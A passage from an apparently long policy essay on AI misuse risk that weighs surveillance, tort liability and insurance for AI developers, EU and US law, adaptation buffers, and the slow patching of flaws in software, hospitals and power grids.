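Bostrom argues that if such a vulnerability exists, a general ability to survive it would require extremely effective preventive policing, probably with surveillance of this kind. This is a reason to develop the capacity, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. But Bostrom does not recommend building such a system, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against. Whether surveillance would work also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the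 preparations look different from things people should be free to do. He suggests starting with limited measures, such as tracking laboratory materials, but warns that they protect against only some dangers.

A surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to react. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though Bostrom accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system would reduce that risk. He also suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse project started in a panic.

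### Abuse and error

The first objection concerns liberty. Bostrom notes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that people who know they are being recorded may become more cautious and conventional. These harms would occur even if the officers followed every rule. Blurring the video also doesn't solve the problem for someone who values privacy in itself.

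Critics also object that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe might not use it for that. Officials might watch their opponents more closely than potential attackers. Vaccines or protective equipment might make the surveillance unnecessary. Bostrom's defenders can reply that he is discussing a danger such defences have failed to stop. That answers the objection about vaccines and equipment within his thought experiment, but a real government would have to decide without knowing whether it faced such a danger.

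Scher and colleagues face a milder form of this objection, because their treaty would centralise computing power and keep track of researchers. They reply that without the treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, which would be worse for liberty. That reply is only as plausible as the assumptions that superintelligence is coming soon and that someone could control it.

Even an honest government would make mistakes, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a country has 100 million people and one in a million is planning an attack, so there are 100 plotters. Suppose also that a detector flags 99% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so about one in 1,000 flagged people would be a plotter. Bostrom imagines that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing 100 innocent people for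 every real plotter, but this detector would flag ten times as many.

Repeated checks would make this worse. If the detector assessed everyone weekly and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of innocent people, or five million, at least once in a year.

A flag need not lead to an arrest. Suppose human reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent people flagged in the first round, but also mistakenly cleared 10% of the plotters. About 1,000 innocent people and 89 plotters would remain under suspicion, a far better ratio than before, but 11 plotters would have been missed. Missing that few might be an excellent result against ordinary crime, but it would not be if each of them could kill millions.

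The same detector works much better on a small group that already deserves attention. If one in 1,000 people who order a dangerous DNA sequence without an obvious reason is a plotter, about half of the people it flags will be plotters. This is a strong argument for monitoring materials before monitoring whole populations. Such a group is harder to find for cyberattacks, because a great many harmless people download a model and run it at home.

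## What can liability achieve?

Liability gives whoever would have to pay for damage a reason to prevent it. This is less direct than monitoring, which aims to catch an attacker in time. Liability can work well against a company that has money and that a court can reach. It barely affects a lone attacker, and it is weaker against a developer whose model could cause damage costing far more than the company is worth.

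### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a developer could spend $3 million a year on better screening, which would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack using its model from 1% to 0.5%. Expected damage would fall by $5 million a year, so the screening is worth buying. But unless the developer has to pay for the damage, it would lose $3 million a year by buying the screening and gain nothing.

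Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if the victim proves that it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation even after taking reasonable precautions, because US law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as one of them.

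Either rule would make the developer buy the screening, but a 0.5% chance of an attack would remain, which amounts to $5 million of expected damage a year. The developer bears that damage under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence. If the model earns $4 million a year after the cost of screening, strict liability would make the developer withdraw it.

Withdrawal would be the right result if the developer's profit were the only benefit. But if other people gain $20 million a year from the model without paying for it, withdrawal would leave society $19 million worse off. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes this objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to rob a crypto wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft would make its model less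 helpful to everybody.

Weil's answer is to subsidise the useful work separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from refusing requests that might lead to a claim. Only a subsidy for specific answers would do that, and it is hard to imagine a government running one.

Weil also argues that a victim suing for negligence must identify a precaution the defendant failed to take, and that for some dangerous behaviour, nobody knows of such a precaution. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could treat releasing the model as careless in itself, just as American courts have accepted that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He seems to be right about the law, but the victim would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable, and strict liability would remove that requirement.

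### The judgment-proof problem

A court cannot collect more than a defendant has. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens both strict liability and negligence. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Suppose a $400 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $1,000 of expected damage, but under strict liability it would save this person only 1% of $30,000, or $300, so they won't buy it.

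A negligence rule does better here. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, taking it removes all liability, so spending $400 avoids an expected loss of $600 (2% of $30,000). In this example, strict liability motivates people who own more than $40,000 to take the precaution, while negligence motivates people who own more than $20,000. Neither rule motivates people who own less than $20,000.

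Shavell's model is about people who cause harm through carelessness, whereas an attacker intends the harm and usually has few assets to lose in court. If damages were only a dollar a record, the person who stole 195 million Mexican citizen records would owe $195 million, and someone with $50,000 could pay about 0.03% of that. Victims also have to identify the attacker before they can sue. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is imposed under criminal law, not through civil liability.

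A large developer can be judgment-proof too if the catastrophe is big enough. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer chooses among three safety regimes to prevent a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The last three columns of the table add the cost of each regime to the expected damage. For the two developers, the expected damage is what each would pay under strict liability, which cannot exceed the company's worth.

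| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Developer worth $5 billion | Developer worth $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $510 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $300 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $250 million |

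The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the smaller developer does best under the basic one. The larger developer would choose the comprehensive regime even though it could pay only a quarter of the damage. So a company may take good care even if it couldn't compensate everyone.

Liability eventually stops giving the larger developer a financial reason to do more safety work. Suppose the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and another $100 million of safety work would halve the remaining risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. The work would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but save the developer only $25 million, less than the work would cost.

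Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule preserves more of the incentive to take care in such cases, because a careful developer may escape liability. By his figures, the smaller developer would adopt the advanced regime if courts required it, because doing so would cost $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic regime. But if courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would save money by staying with the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

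### Weil's proposal: charge for the near miss

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for that risk before such a catastrophe happens, through *punitive damages*, which a court adds to the victim's compensation.

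Suppose a developer's practices create a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe with $1 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for. The expected damage is $1 billion. The same practices also create a 5% chance of a near miss, such as an AI-assisted attack that fails at a late stage after injuring a few people. If a court would add $20 billion to the compensation for the near miss, the developer's expected extra payment would be 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion, which equals the expected damage from the catastrophe. The developer would then have a financial reason to take the catastrophe into account, because it would be charged for the risk after a near miss, when it could still pay.

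The right award depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe were really 0.01%, it would be $2 billion. A developer worth $5 billion also couldn't pay a $20 billion award, so the judgment-proof problem can recur even after a near miss.

US law would have to change as well. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as obstacles. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes the full proposal, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

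Weil concedes that the threat of punitive damages can deter only catastrophes associated with smaller, more likely incidents. Computer attacks produce many such incidents. An engineered pandemic might produce none, so the proposal is weakest where a single attack could do the most harm.

A developer could also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this danger in a reply to readers of his post. He would base the award on how closely the small incident and the catastrophe are linked, making it large only if preventing the incident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This condition is sensible, but to apply it a jury would need to understand the causes of a catastrophe that has never happened.

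Ramakrishnan worries more generally that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers. A developer that tests for a danger and finds it creates a document that a victim's lawyer can use, possibly to get punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive not to test. This incentive is particularly harmful in AI because governments rely on developers to discover new risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be backed by regulators or independent experts who can make developers investigate.

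### Insurance

Insurance could supply the money a developer lacks, but few would buy enough voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on damages they would never have had to pay. The law would therefore have to require insurance.

According to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, whether compulsory insurance makes anyone more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If the $5 billion developer had to insure against the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion with the basic safety regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. If the insurer could tell which regime the developer used, an extra $190 million of safety spending would save $1.8 billion in premiums. If it couldn't tell, the premium would be the same under both regimes, and the developer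 would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because its own $5 billion would no longer be at risk.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's staff and records could give insurers some of this information, but cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. CSIS wants the US government to start with a database of AI incidents, which would help insurers set prices.

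AI developers may be unable to buy enough insurance at any price. Econofact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits over emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

A law that required insurance no one could get would amount to a ban. A lower requirement would be easier to meet, but mostly for rich companies. Shavell notes that such rules can keep people with few assets out of an activity even when they ought to take part. In AI, this would mean that fewer developers build the best models.

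### When someone else commits the crime

A developer sued over an attack will say that the attacker caused the harm. Courts often accept this kind of argument from companies that sell ordinary goods. A car dealer in the United States, for example, generally has no duty to check that customers have a driving licence.

The argument is weaker if the company's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. In a 2008 case over a death in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory keeping anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue that a developer could be liable if it stored a dangerous model carelessly and someone stole the weights.

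Most models combine features of the car and the anthrax. Millions of people use them for ordinary work, and a few might use them in an attack. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be indefensible to excuse developers from all liability for misuse, but he doesn't try to settle how far that liability should extend. A developer that ignored repeated warnings about one account would be in a much worse position than one whose model answered a single harmless-looking question.

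### Published weights

Negligence law can apply to a developer that publishes weights, even for free. But the victim has to show which model the attacker used, and developers have no record of how downloaded models are used. Suppose an attacker was equally likely to have used any of five open-weight models. There is then only a 20% chance that any given developer's model was used, and courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. The victim could lose against all five developers, even if all of them had been careless.

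Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement that plaintiffs identify whose product harmed them. In 1980 California's supreme court considered claims by women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. A similar rule for AI would need some measure of each model's share, and nobody can count the copies. A developer could also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used an equivalent model, which becomes more plausible as the capability spreads.

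The spread of dangerous capabilities would also weaken Weil's case for strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that under an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous. If many developers build models with these capabilities, a court may decide that building them has become common.

The difficulty of proof could encourage developers to publish their models rather than host them. Suppose a victim has an 80% chance of proving which model the attacker used if its developer hosts it and keeps records, but only a 10% chance if the attacker downloaded it. For each $100 million of damage, a developer would expect to pay $80 million if it hosted the model and $10 million if it published it. Publishing would therefore reduce its expected liability unless it made attacks at least eight times as likely. Ramakrishnan notes that this incentive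 exists under both rules, but that negligence partly offsets it because a jury can treat the riskier form of release as careless.

### People who modify or host a model

Liability can shift to whoever modifies a model. If a university carelessly fine-tunes one for medical diagnosis, Ramakrishnan would hold the university, not the original developer, liable for a wrong diagnosis, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. This works when the modifier is a hospital or a company, but it works badly when a hobbyist strips out a model's safeguards and posts the result online, because the hobbyist probably can't pay damages.

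The victim might then seek compensation from the original developer. Removing safeguards takes so little effort that a developer should expect it, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the hobbyist. But a court that held developers responsible for all modifications would discourage them from publishing even fairly safe models.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers are better targets for liability because they have revenue, can keep records and can close accounts. A site that only distributes the files can at least delete a dangerous model once somebody reports it. American courts have not settled how far such a site is responsible for files its users upload, because a 1996 federal law protects websites from many claims over other people's content.

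### Developers abroad

An American victim could try to sue Moonshot, a Beijing company, over one of its published models, but the court would first have to decide that it had jurisdiction. If the victim won, the court could seize only assets within its reach, and a Chinese court might not enforce the judgment. A foreign developer with few assets in the United States is therefore judgment-proof there, even if it has large assets at home.

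Local companies that host or resell the model are easier to sue, which gives them a reason to check what they offer. But someone who downloads the weights directly doesn't deal with these companies. Liability that binds only domestic developers could also shift users towards foreign models, much as safety arbitrage would under uneven rules on outputs.

### European law in late 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

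Several provisions bear on the hard cases:

- A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from its importer or its authorised representative there.
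- The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but only individuals can seek compensation. After an attack on a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover a ransom it had paid.

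Courts have not yet decided whether model weights released for free count as commercial when their publisher also sells hosted access. It is also unclear whether a model is defective merely because a criminal can misuse it. Gomes interprets the directive as covering companies that deploy modified models, but warns that liability does not address non-commercial misuse.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law still governs fault-based claims.

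### American law and the November lawsuit

American states have regulated frontier developers without making them automatically liable for catastrophes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither gives victims a new right to damages, but a victim could use a developer's failure to follow its plan as evidence of negligence. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers under rules similar to those for defective products.

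Ordinary negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers throughout the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide, but the parties settled. Such cases involve one user and one company that kept the conversations, so they offer little guidance on how a court would handle a mass attack using downloaded weights.

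On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and uses the companies' own warnings against them, including Anthropic's statement about insurance.

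The suit avoids the judgment-proof problem because it asks for an order rather than damages, and a company can obey an order to stop however large the catastrophe might have been. But private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property through the practice they complain about, and the judge would have to decide that building advanced AI is unlawful or unfair when no statute forbids it. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

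An order would bind only the five defendants. It could impose the joint pause they have not managed to agree on, but Moonshot and Z.AI could keep publishing weights.

### Reaching small actors through their suppliers

Liability suits cases where a few large developers hold the dangerous capabilities, because victims can identify those developers, who have a lot to lose and can afford effective precautions. Regulation needs to supplement liability where the possible damage far exceeds the developers' assets.

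Liability can work against small actors only through the companies that supply them. Firms that make DNA to order are probably the best candidates, because an insurer can test their screening by placing a suspicious order. Compulsory insurance would therefore be more likely to improve the behaviour of these firms than that of AI developers, whose precautions are harder to observe. A small DNA company might still be unable to pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, but if it failed such a test, it could lose its insurance and therefore its right to trade long before a pandemic happened.

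Cloud companies and developers of hosted models are the next best candidates for liability, since they can identify customers and cut them off. A court could reasonably expect a cloud company to check identities and respond to warnings, but not to detect every attack. A developer that hosts its own model sees more of what customers do and could owe a stricter duty. Such liability would not affect a person who downloads a foreign model, runs it at home and attacks a computer network, unless the attack also requires something from a supplier within a court's jurisdiction.

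## Can defences be ready before the capabilities spread?

A hospital can't stop a stranger from attacking its network with a downloaded foreign model, but it can repair the network first. If restrictions only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, much of their value depends on whether potential victims use the delay to prepare. For computer attacks, the delay has recently been long enough for a well-run company to fix a known flaw, but many hospitals and utilities take longer or can't install the fix at all. Some preparations for a pandemic take years, so they have to begin before anyone has the capability.

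### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for using the delay before capabilities spread to prepare defences. She accepts that AI models could help small groups carry out catastrophic attacks, but disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that governments should keep such models away from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks this would be ineffective and bad for freedom.

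Her main reason is that the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier, such as a limit on the largest training runs, has to cover only a few expensive projects, however much the technology improves. But helping a novice to engineer smallpox takes a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford to reach each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could track large quantities of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and stop fewer people.

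Toner therefore treats the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by publishing weights later, which she supports, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it appears. If tests let researchers forecast a capability eight months ahead and open-weight models then took five months to catch up, defenders would have 13 months to prepare.

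Early warnings can be premature, though. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and noted that OpenAI had described its models as close to giving meaningful help. The large laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit from using models. Preparing for a pandemic would have been worthwhile anyway, since pandemics occur naturally, but repeated false alarms could make people slower to act on a correct warning.

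Toner's examples of preparation include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch. She concedes that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly made already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

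When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want open releases delayed by a year or two, not permanently banned, which is close to her own view. Hendrycks and colleagues do want a permanent ban, which would require ever tighter controls as models get cheaper.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to work out what the preparation should consist of. They describe harm from AI as a chain of events. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. *Adaptation* takes the first two steps as given and tries to interrupt the rest. Suppose a small group wants to use AI to attack a city's electricity grid:

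- **Avoidance** makes the attempt less likely or more difficult. Governments can agree to prosecute such attackers across borders, and improve their ability to detect intruders in critical systems.
- **Defence** lowers the chance that an attempt does harm. Operators can use AI to find and patch flaws, and warn each other about attacks.
- **Remedy** limits the damage once the power is out. Hospitals can install backup generators, the city can practise restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

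The effects of these measures multiply. If there are ten attempts a year, 20% of them succeed and each success does $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $2 billion a year. Halving any one of these factors would cut this to $1 billion, and halving all three would cut it to $250 million. The benefit would be smaller if attackers moved to a less prepared city.

Bernardi and colleagues present their examples as aids to brainstorming and don't rank them. They define *resilience* as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and they have much less time to adapt to AI. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation to complement restrictions, and recommend releasing models in stages to give people longer to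 adapt.

### One chokepoint or many defences

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more critical of restrictions. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends entirely on controlling access to capable models. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. Resilience spreads defences across society, so attackers have to get past more than one.

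Their essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's risks justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of expected harm, not harm that has already happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
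- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic arguably had all three, since it restricted a company and its customers by letter to prevent attacks that others might carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such measures will multiply. To keep a capability scarce as models improve, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish.

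The second mark is less useful for separating good policies from bad ones. Kapoor and Narayanan support screening orders for synthetic DNA, even though this also burdens companies that have harmed nobody. They could reply that screening inconveniences far fewer people than a ban on open models would, but then they would be judging policies by the size of the burden.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that software engineers have lived with superhuman flaw-finding tools for years. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, can search on a scale that no person can match. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them too, and software became more secure. The two recall that on the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, while the open-weight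 model Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

The weakest part of their case is government policy on resilience, which they themselves call "underwhelming". Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a company may take only an order from the president. Their example of recent federal effort is a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination on cyber risks. Even if resilience is better than nonproliferation, it won't protect anyone unless governments fund it. Restrictions may be partly why policy on resilience is weak. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that concentrating on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading computer systems.

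### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Project Glasswing is the most ambitious attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer, and it has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. By October 2026 it had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In about its first month, the project reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 by the first update. Those patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

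The share of flaws with confirmed patches had not improved by late November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or 12%. The 18,000 issues in the title were in Anthropic's own systems, where it has the staff and authority to fix them.

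VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a broader count, which looks even worse: Anthropic had marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some findings are duplicates or mistakes, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. There are fewer real unpatched flaws than the raw figures imply, but maintainers must still spend time on the false reports. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying people who report flaws, but the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have forced some programmes that do this to close, including curl's.

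Users then have to install the patch. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to fix others. The data are from February 2026, before the largest recent jumps in AI hacking skills. The Center for Internet Security cites a Verizon estimate that critical flaws took 43 days to fix fully. That is about half of Poireault's 87 days, but it is up from 32 days a year earlier, and the typical organisation also had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with.

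The delay before flaws are disclosed also uses up part of the buffer. Anthropic explains that, by convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before disclosing it, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait only 30 days for serious flaws. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day a new frontier model appears, and owners start fixing their systems only once they learn of it. If owners fix a constant proportion of the remaining systems each day, and take 87 days to fix half of them, the share still exposed after *t* days of work is 2^(−*t*/87). The table shows the share that would still be exposed when an open-weight model caught up, using AISI's range of four to seven months for the time that takes.

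| Time until an open-weight model catches up | Still exposed after 90-day secrecy | Still exposed after 30-day secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 79% | 49% |
| 5 months | 62% | 38% |
| 7 months | 38% | 24% |

The real shares would be lower if owners installed patches before disclosure, and higher if no patch was ready. Earlier disclosure also helps attackers learn where to look sooner. Even so, the calculation suggests that shortening the slow steps can help as much as lengthening the lag. With a four-month lag, cutting the secrecy period by 60 days has the same effect as adding 60 days to the lag.

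Some software companies can already act quickly. Oracle patched AI-discovered flaws in Java the same day that news of them came out in November, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026). A month earlier, some operators had taken their sites offline because of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026), but an intensive care unit can't shut down while it waits for a patch.

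### Hospitals and power grids

Healthcare organisations take a median of 58 days to fix serious weaknesses that hired testers find, according to SecurityBrief Asia. That would fit inside the buffer, but they fix only 57.4% of these weaknesses. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that 99% of healthcare organisations have at least one device with a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. Suppliers usually release patches for critical flaws in the non-medical devices within about 14 days, so much of the delay comes after a patch is available.

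Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to install security updates. An update can interrupt a patient's treatment, and manufacturers can't force hospitals to install one, according to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025). In *Patching Up*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at nine healthcare organisations and three device manufacturers. They found the process so laborious and costly that they doubted whether conventional patching could work without overwhelming healthcare. A longer buffer wouldn't help equipment that nobody maintains. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a survey of medical imaging services that anyone can reach over the internet, estimates that up to half of them receive no security maintenance.

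Power stations and water plants face similar limits. Their control systems have to keep running safely in a configuration the supplier has approved, as *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) explains, so engineers can't simply install an update and restart. In 2025, the median public exploit appeared 24 days after the flaw was disclosed, according to *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* by the industrial security company Dragos. Dragos also found that a quarter of the advisories it reviewed offered neither a patch nor another remedy.

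However, operators don't need to patch everything at once. Dragos classed only 3% of 2025's flaws as needing immediate action, according to *Launched*, the announcement of its annual review. Operators could patch another 71% during the next maintenance period or protect against them in other ways, such as disconnecting a machine from the internet. Those proportions are based on attackers in 2025, and AI that combines several minor flaws into one attack could make more of them urgent.

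AI could also protect machines that nobody can patch. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes training models on a grid's normal readings so that they can spot suspicious activity before it damages equipment. Small utilities would need tested tools, simple instructions and public support to use such models. Operators also need to recover faster. In a SANS Institute survey of more than 330 industrial security specialists, operators detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours, but almost one in five incidents took over a month to fix completely. By Bernardi and colleagues' classification, operators have improved their detection more than their ability to remedy the harm.

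### Vaccines and early detection

The buffer in biology may not match AISI's four to seven months for computer attacks, and defences there take longer to prepare. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and 326 days later Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. Producing enough for most of the world took much longer. Governments and vaccine funders have since adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

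Even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late without other measures. If ten infections doubled every five days, there would be about ten million after 100 days. If masks and other precautions slowed the doubling time to ten days, there would be about 10,000. A stockpile of protective equipment can therefore make a vaccine far more useful, and the equipment works whether or not anybody predicted the pathogen.

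Scientists can't make a vaccine for an unknown pathogen before it appears, but they can build factories, plan trials and test broadly effective drugs in advance. Detection systems take time to build. The United States set up a national system for monitoring viruses in wastewater in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 17 months later it had a little over 400 sites. A government that started such a programme only when a frontier model became dangerous would probably not finish it if the capabilities spread a few months later. In biology, early forecasts and preparations that also help against natural outbreaks therefore matter more than another month's delay in publishing a model's weights.

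### Why the balance differs by field

The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both have it. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak expects AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity. Companies leave flaws in their software partly because they would rather pay programmers to add features. If AI makes programming almost free, they could fix the flaws as well. AI could also help with *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified. A small hospital could afford AI agents that install updates and monitor its network around the clock.

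The last of these would address the delays described above, although an agent can't install a patch that doesn't exist. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders and that new kinds of attack are possible in the short run. His argument is therefore mainly about the eventual balance between attack and defence, while the adaptation buffer is meant for the transition. Poireault notes that the transition could get worse because, as AI makes attacks cheaper, criminals may start to target smaller companies that were previously not worth the effort.

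Barak is less sure about biology. Attackers also face practical obstacles there, but biological weapons may depend on information more than other weapons of mass destruction do, because many people could obtain the equipment. Defences are harder to copy than software repairs, which millions of machines can download in a day, because each dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and injected. Barak sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to "buy time" for stronger defences.

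He also suggests that defenders could stay ahead by having more compute. If intelligence increases with compute, a defender with much more of it could predict an attacker's strategy and use strategies the attacker doesn't know about. Well-behaved companies and governments own far more chips than any low-resource actor, so on this view they could keep their advantage even as open-weight models spread.

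The size of that advantage depends on what the defenders have to protect. If they have 100 times as much compute as an attacker but divide it equally among 1,000 different networks, each network gets a tenth of the compute that the attacker can use against it. If all 1,000 networks run the same software, the defenders can use all their compute to secure that software and share the result. They may also have the source code, which an attacker often lacks. Barak's argument is therefore strong for widely used programs but weaker for a hospital's unusual mix of old machines.

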